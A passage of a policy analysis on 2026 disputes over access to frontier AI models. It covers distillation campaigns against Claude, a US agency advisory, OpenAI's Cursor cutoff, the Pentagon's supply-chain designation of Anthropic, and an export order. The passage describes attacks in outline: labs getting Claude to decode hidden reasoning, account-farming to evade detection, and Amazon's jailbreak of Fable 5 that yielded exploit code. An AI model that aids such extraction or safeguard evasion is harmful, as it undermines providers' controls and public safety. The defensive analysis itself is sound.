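Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, over weeks or months. An account active for 60 days would have sent about 11 requests a day. Many people who program with Claude send more than that, because a programming tool can make a separate request for each step of a job. A limit low enough to stop the distillers would stop many ordinary customers first.

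Later campaigns used their accounts very differently. The figures below come from Anthropic's September report, Lawfare's coverage of Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba, and, for the developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The averages are rounded.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
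|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 | 11, if active for 60 days |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,820 | 280 |

A cap of 100 requests a day per account would have blocked most of Zhipu's traffic and most of Alibaba's at its peak, but it would have had little or no effect on Moonshot's. Alibaba could have kept up its peak volume with about 30,000 accounts, not many more than Anthropic says Alibaba used in the spring. Caps make distillation more expensive, but they don't stop a company that can buy accounts in bulk.

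Detection therefore depends on finding what the accounts have in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as a single operation.

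The operators try to hide these patterns. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Even when Anthropic has linked a group of accounts, it may not know whom they serve. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Developers can also buy exchanges with a model that others have collected. Anthropic states that Chinese labs have bought them from resellers, including transfer stations. This supports what Chinese developers told Qian about the sale of logs, although Anthropic doesn't say how much the labs bought. Linking accounts would help little here, because the requests came from real customers with varied purposes and the copying happened elsewhere.

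### What happened after the disclosure

Distillation continued after Anthropic exposed it. By September, the company had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Infobae reports more than 3.4 million from Zhipu in June and July. These four figures total about 190 million, almost twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

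According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had also begun to pass some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers believed Kimi or a DeepSeek model had answered. The companies got realistic tasks for training, along with Claude's answers.

Anthropic assessed that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This customer asked what looked like Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic introduced its ownership ban partly to keep Claude away from the Chinese military, but this user may have reached Claude unintentionally, and the user's data ended up with an American company.

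Technical defences have had mixed results. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its raw reasoning, and Anthropic's servers use the reference to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to make Claude turn these references back into full text. Another lab tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), in October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation and separated its models more strictly from one another.

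Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. A few thousand false customers are easier to hide among millions than among a few hundred organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

### The advisory from three US agencies

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all of which except StepFun also appear on Anthropic's list. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

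Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the signs that providers should watch for:

- an account that works around the clock with no idle periods
- a subscription with an unusual ratio of use to price, or one that handles as much traffic as a whole company
- a new subscription that reaches its maximum almost immediately
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
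- sudden changes in the information that identifies an account

The agencies recommend checking identities more strictly and sharing more information, such as IP addresses and the timing of requests. A model developer, a cloud company and a reseller may each see only a harmless fraction of one campaign.

They also recommend making the answers less useful for training a student model. A provider can shorten the visible reasoning, vary the style, or reach a correct answer in different ways, so that the student has no consistent pattern to learn. It can add controlled random noise to the outputs, although this can make them less accurate. It can also send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

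### Customers who never find out

Honest customers show many of the same signs. A law firm may run software that sorts documents all night. A programmer may use up a new subscription on the first day, and a class of students may send nearly identical prompts within the same hour. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand legitimate accounts, a provider with 2 million such accounts would give worse answers to 2,000 of them.

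These customers would pay full price for weaker answers than they ordered. They might blame their own software for the poor results, or build a product on them. An applicant whom OpenAI or Anthropic rejects for a cyber programme at least knows about the decision and can apply again.

Keeping a downgrade secret is meant to stop the distiller from moving to another account, but it could mislead innocent customers for longer than it misleads distillers. The agencies themselves describe the distilling companies as having sophisticated ways of checking answers for defensive tampering. A lab that scores every answer it collects would probably notice a drop in quality sooner than a small business would.

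Providers can be more open. Anthropic, for example, notifies Fable 5 users when it sends a suspected distillation request to Opus 4.8 instead. Before changing any answers, a provider could also ask the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity. This would annoy some honest customers, but they could clear themselves by verifying.

The agencies advise providers to inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a provider can inform only the researchers it knows about. A doctoral student who sends thousands of similar test questions through an ordinary account looks a lot like a distiller, and might publish measurements of a model other than the one they meant to test.

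### Claims that don't fit the calendar

The advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, so they can't have contributed to the original version of either model.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, which could explain some of the mismatch. For each of the eight, the table gives the first update released at least four weeks after the source model. Four weeks is an arbitrary minimum for collecting answers and training on them.

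| Source model | Released | First DeepSeek update at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

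The list makes sense if "R1 and V3" means every version up to the end of 2025. In that case the stated period is wrong, since GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all appeared after mid-2025. The agencies may have combined evidence from a longer campaign but given only the dates of its first part. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". No OpenAI models have those names, but they resemble GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

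The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. But that figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, written when only the older GPT models on the list existed. DeepSeek may have distilled those, but most of the models on the list came out too late to affect the figure.

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, shortly before Kimi K3 came out, which left too little time for the data to influence pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. There could have been enough time for post-training, which refines particular skills with far fewer examples. If DeepSeek could collect 12 million exchanges in two weeks, Moonshot could have gathered plenty of material in a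 similar time.

Anthropic's own report fits this claim poorly. Only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was a distillation case, probably Zhipu's. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too difficult, and switched to Opus 4.6. The requests Anthropic saw from Moonshot went overwhelmingly to Opus. The agencies may have intelligence Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from resellers. The safeguard against distillation may also have redirected some Fable requests to Opus 4.8.

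The list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot didn't need to get past any access control to use it.

These mistakes cast little doubt on whether the campaigns happened. Anthropic described them in more detail, and according to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google had also reported distillation attacks in February. But the mistakes make it unwise to rely on the advisory to establish which model contributed to which, and a government would need to know that to punish a particular company.

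### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

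Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects defences against distillation to slow some Chinese labs in the near term, because these defences affect the post-training of intermediate releases. He thinks limits on computing power would matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The evidence fits this distinction, since the labs mostly collected examples of reasoning, coding and tool use, which developers usually refine in post-training.

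The best sign that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai, which missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and new American restrictions on computing threatened to delay the model further. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is true, the company can still make progress in other ways.

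The number of exchanges shows that Chinese labs consider Claude's answers worth a lot of effort, but not how much those answers improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the labs can do. Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of how quickly Chinese labs catch up on coding and reasoning, but the public evidence doesn't support calling it the core of their work.

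In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had used distillation themselves warned that developers who rely too much on it may neglect original research and end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### Sanctions that Washington has threatened

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that copied models could lose their guardrails. In a memo, he promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, and the administration was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten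 any Chinese lab, and the volume of distillation Anthropic recorded over the next three months suggests it didn't.

In private, Chinese officials were less dismissive. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official.

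On 23 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft. American companies need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. CTB with Zhou Zhou reported that, as of 15 October, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation.

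A listing would do little to stop the requests. The accused companies already break Anthropic's rules by reaching Claude under false names, and a transfer station that ignores those rules would probably ignore the list too. A listing could still hurt a company that needs American chips or foreign investors, and so make distillation less attractive. Alibaba has much more international business to lose than a small start-up. It denied Anthropic's accusation in June and did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the larger one in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

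Sanctions would also require the US government to decide when distillation becomes theft, which Bessent's statement leaves open. Chinese developers also seem unsure where the line is. According to a person familiar with the discussions, they have asked China's industry regulator in recent months how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

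## Access withdrawn from named customers

A provider knows who its large business customers are, whereas it has to search for distillers among thousands of false accounts. An engineer can cut off a customer in seconds by disabling its key. The provider takes much longer to decide whether the contract allows this, how much notice to give, and whether losing the customer is worth it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off the programming tool Cursor, postponed the cutoff on the day it was due, and cancelled it about three weeks later.

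### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. Users choose a model from a menu, and Cursor sends their requests to the model's developer under Cursor's own contract. OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought Cursor for $60 billion. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, so Cursor now belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors.

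Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be "confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service" because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule but objected to its owner, as Anthropic had in its ban on Chinese-controlled companies.

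OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause in its custom agreement with Cursor, which let it cancel only within a limited time after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI hasn't published the clause, but the window was probably 90 days, because OpenAI described 12 November as the latest date it could choose, and that was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. Under the clause, OpenAI didn't have to prove that anyone had misused its models. The clause may also explain why OpenAI waited until August, although SpaceX had held an option to buy Cursor since April.

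Cursor got 76 days' notice and could keep using the models it already had, as OpenAI withheld only its future models, including Astra. OpenAI said that as AI capabilities advance, it has "a new level of accountability" to make sure customers use Astra within its terms. Many customers have less protection than Cursor had. Members of OpenAI's cyber programme, for example, can lose access at the company's discretion.

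OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own programming tool, Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a weapon in that competition. In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had jointly released a rival model, Grok 4.5. OpenAI may still have been sincerely concerned about breached terms, since a company that fears distillation by a competitor has both a contractual and a commercial reason to act.

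### What the cutoff would have blocked

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models made up about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and that the companies were talking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and the figure doesn't show how many programmers depended on OpenAI for their hardest tasks. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

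The cutoff would mainly have ended Cursor's role as a reseller of OpenAI's models. An OpenAI help page explained how users could keep using the models inside Cursor with a personal API key, a Codex extension, or an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A personal key would have worked only for chat and for agents running on the user's own computer, not for autocomplete or cloud agents.

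That makes it a weaker safeguard than it first seems. It is unclear whether Cursor's software would still have handled prompts and answers for users with their own keys. If it did, SpaceX might have kept access to some of the material OpenAI was worried about, and OpenAI would have dealt with thousands of individual accounts instead of one company it could hold to a contract.

These users had little ground to object. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those the provider drops. A developer who relied every day on an OpenAI model in Cursor could complain publicly or change tools, but was not a party to the contract between the two companies.

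### An extension and a new agreement

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. By then the companies were negotiating. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of the month. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new agreement the two companies announced on 2 December. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had specifically refused to supply.

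OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both teams. Neither company disclosed financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The companies didn't explain what the protections are. The "technical progress" might be a way to keep OpenAI's answers out of SpaceX's training data, or limits on bulk requests. Outsiders can't tell whether anything except a promise stops SpaceX from training Grok on OpenAI's answers.

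Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch about why OpenAI relented. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. No evidence confirms either guess. But OpenAI gave the record of Musk's companies as its reason in August, and that record was the same in December. Either the new protections are much stronger than the old contract, or commercial interests influenced OpenAI more than it admitted at one of the two dates.

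### Anthropic cuts off Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic had acted faster in two earlier cases. In June 2025 Windsurf, another AI code editor, lost most of its direct access to Claude. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for long-term partners.

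Anthropic had cut off Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was expected to buy the company, but OpenAI never completed the purchase. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July and announced that Claude was available there again.

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, violating terms that forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard industry practice, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

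| | Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Cursor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Expected purchase by a rival, scarce computing capacity | Use that broke the ban on building competing products | New owner whose companies had broken contracts |
| Notice | Under five days, by Windsurf's account | Not public | 76 days |
| Access left open | Other suppliers and users' own keys | Benchmarking and safety evaluation | Users' own keys, Codex and cloud providers |
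| Outcome | Access returned under a different owner | OpenAI lost general access | The cutoff never took effect |

A server cannot enforce the exception for benchmarking on its own, because a request that tests Claude's programming ability can be identical to one that helps an engineer build a competing product. Anthropic can disable OpenAI's general key and issue a narrower one, but OpenAI's staff still decide what to do with the answers.

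Providers also have to decide who counts as a rival. MindStudio, a software vendor, lists xAI among the companies for which Anthropic has restricted Claude. If that is right, Anthropic restricted a direct competitor but kept supporting Cursor after xAI's owner bought it. Anthropic may see a difference between a laboratory that trains models and an editor that resells them, although it also restricted access for Windsurf, which is such an editor. Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's usage, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to be more lenient.

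### The Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude and demanded that Anthropic change the limits in its contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from a court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, one on "lethal autonomous warfare" and one on "mass surveillance of Americans".

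In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

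The Department could have stopped buying Claude, as any customer can when it dislikes a supplier's terms. The designation went further by letting the government forbid its contractors and subcontractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the Department. A military equipment maker that did not object to Anthropic's terms might now have to remove Claude from its systems.

The Department argued that a model with such limits was unreliable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it pointed to two incidents. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The Department warned that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply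 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government also called the software "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, though it dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with the Department's installed copy of ClaudeGov, the government version.

Anthropic denied that it was a supply chain risk. It argued that the law requires the supplier to have a malicious purpose, that the Department had other reasonable options, and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

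A supplier has few ways to enforce a use restriction of this kind. Anthropic can train the model to refuse, and its staff can object when they hear of a planned operation. The government cited both as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. If a supplier can lose its contracts for enforcing a clause, the clause has little practical effect.

The Department's position has some merit, though. An army that depends on a model needs to know in advance what the model will do, and even a justified refusal would be dangerous in the middle of an operation. But the Department knew about Anthropic's two exceptions beforehand and could plan without those uses. Unexpected refusals on other subjects are a stronger argument for the government, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the ones the court cited.

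### Two courts reach different results

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One is section 3252 of Title 10, which covers defence procurement. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude suppliers at any level of a government contract.

| | Federal district court in California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
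|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The designation was unconstitutional retaliation | The court rejected the claim |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Department won, two votes to one |

The appeals court read FASCSA as not requiring a bad motive. It didn't dispute the Californian court's conclusions that section 3252 does require one and that Anthropic had none. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and found "ample support" for the decision. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

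Anthropic's August victory therefore helped it little in practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had to win only once and that contractors relying on Claude still face legal risk and disruption.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They called the designation a pretext because Hegseth announced it four days before his formal determination, and they argued that the Department had skipped the assessment the law requires. They also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards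 the Pentagon might dislike.

The dates support their suspicion. Hegseth made his announcement on the day his ultimatum expired, which suggests that he was responding to the refusal rather than to a newly discovered danger. The Department's later behaviour also supports it, since the NSA, which is part of the Department, was using Claude Mythos Preview in April. However, a refusal can itself reveal a risk if the customer had been counting on the refused uses.

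On 18 November the administration urged the court not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not yet decided, so the exclusion remained in place.

### Which customers a contract can control

How quickly a provider cuts off a customer depends less on how much the customer relies on it than on how much notice the contract requires and what the provider would lose. That reliance determines how much the cutoff hurts. Anthropic withdrew Claude from Windsurf, which needed it to keep its users, but also from OpenAI, which had its own models.

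Cursor was also a known customer, yet OpenAI couldn't or wouldn't act quickly. The purchase of Cursor gave OpenAI the right to cancel, but it also strengthened Cursor's negotiating position. By August, Cursor had a rich owner with its own models, and Anthropic was ready to supply more of Claude.

xAI is the best example here of a hidden breach. OpenAI's announcement relied on Musk's testimony, not on anything its servers had recorded. OpenAI may have detected the distillation earlier without saying so, but in public it needed an admission from the other side. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the Chinese developers it accused, because accounts under false names gave it no contract worth enforcing.

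Anthropic kept its two prohibitions despite the Pentagon's attempt to renegotiate them, and lost the Pentagon as a customer, along with some contractors who had no say. SpaceX kept its access and accepted new restrictions on the outputs. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI and SpaceX could each offer the other something, while the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up its restrictions entirely and could punish it under federal law for refusing.

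## The US order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon could remove Claude only from its own work and that of its contractors. The Commerce Department had a much wider effect in June 2026, when it used its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to shut out Americans as well, and no customer could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

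### From launch to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main instruction, that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

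The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening the company disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* repeats a Bloomberg report that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, the model from April.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign employees, and to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

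Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day and to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards.

| Period | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
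| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Listed US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public | The approved US institutions, with others still waiting |

Press accounts disagree about whether Mythos 5 was still restricted in July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that each model was available again to its users. NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* said that access to Mythos 5 was limited and that the status of its international users, including the European Commission, was undefined. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported that Australian agencies had not regained Mythos.

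The licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June, but not everyone who had been promised access to Mythos 5 got it back. Anthropic had restored the model only to the US organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government about its other American and foreign partners, so Bove's description was too generous. As far as the public statements show, the remaining restriction rested on an understanding between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had a strong reason to respect it because Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement.

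### What Amazon found

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about a researcher's finding. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

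Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his first letter, though he cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. An American export order against Anthropic could not restrict access to Kimi, which is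 a Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

Anthropic also argued that getting past a classifier isn't necessarily dangerous. It had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that only requests that looked clearly safe got through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin. Anthropic thought Amazon had found a minor jailbreak, which gets answers to requests within this margin, rather than a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

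Anthropic's argument about this technique is convincing on the evidence it published, although the company ran the comparison itself. The government could still reasonably worry that someone who got past the safeguards within days of the launch might get further with more time. But that worry applies to every frontier model, since no provider claims to stop all jailbreaks. It is a better reason for closer testing than for an emergency order against one company.

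Officials may also have worried about Chinese access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. Semafor reported that officials thought one of Anthropic's partners, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. A list of approved American institutions makes more sense as a response to worries about China than to Amazon's jailbreak, which involved Fable 5.

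Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Anthropic, however, received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request. Its reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 might explain the difference even if officials weren't retaliating, but the earlier dispute probably hurt Anthropic's position.

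### A letter to one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. The department usually does this by publishing rules that describe the technology, so any company can check whether its products are covered. It can also notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department sent Anthropic such a letter and published no general rule for other developers.

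According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, the department relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for using the second power, but it found no precedent for using that power to require a licence for every foreign person.

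The letter also covered deemed exports. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. For example, an American company may need a licence to show a controlled chip design to a foreign engineer in its California office, because the engineer could learn how to make the chip and take that knowledge home.

This idea fits some uses of an AI model better than others. A foreign researcher who can copy Fable 5's weights receives something comparable to the chip design. When a foreign customer asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the calculation may take place entirely in the United States. Hoefer asks whether the export in such a case is the weights, the calculation that produces the answer, or the capability itself.

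Mayer Brown's lawyers also point out that the export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter didn't identify that other thing. The department had also held for years that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. If each answer from a model counts as an export, many ordinary online services could need licences. Lutnick's order covered every use of the two models, which counts against a narrower reading that the department cared only about answers that help someone attack a computer.

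Without a published rule, other developers couldn't tell which abilities would prompt a similar letter. Hoefer warns that individual decisions like this can gradually become rules before anyone has debated them as rules. Such decisions let the government act quickly, which matters if a model is dangerous, but it could have acted just as quickly with a temporary order that included reasons and a review date.

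### The challenge that never reached a ruling

An opponent of the order could have argued that an API answer isn't an export, that the department had skipped required steps, or that it lacked evidence of a military-intelligence risk. The first argument was probably the strongest in court, because it was about whether the department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency, so it would be harder to win by arguing that the department had used its powers badly.

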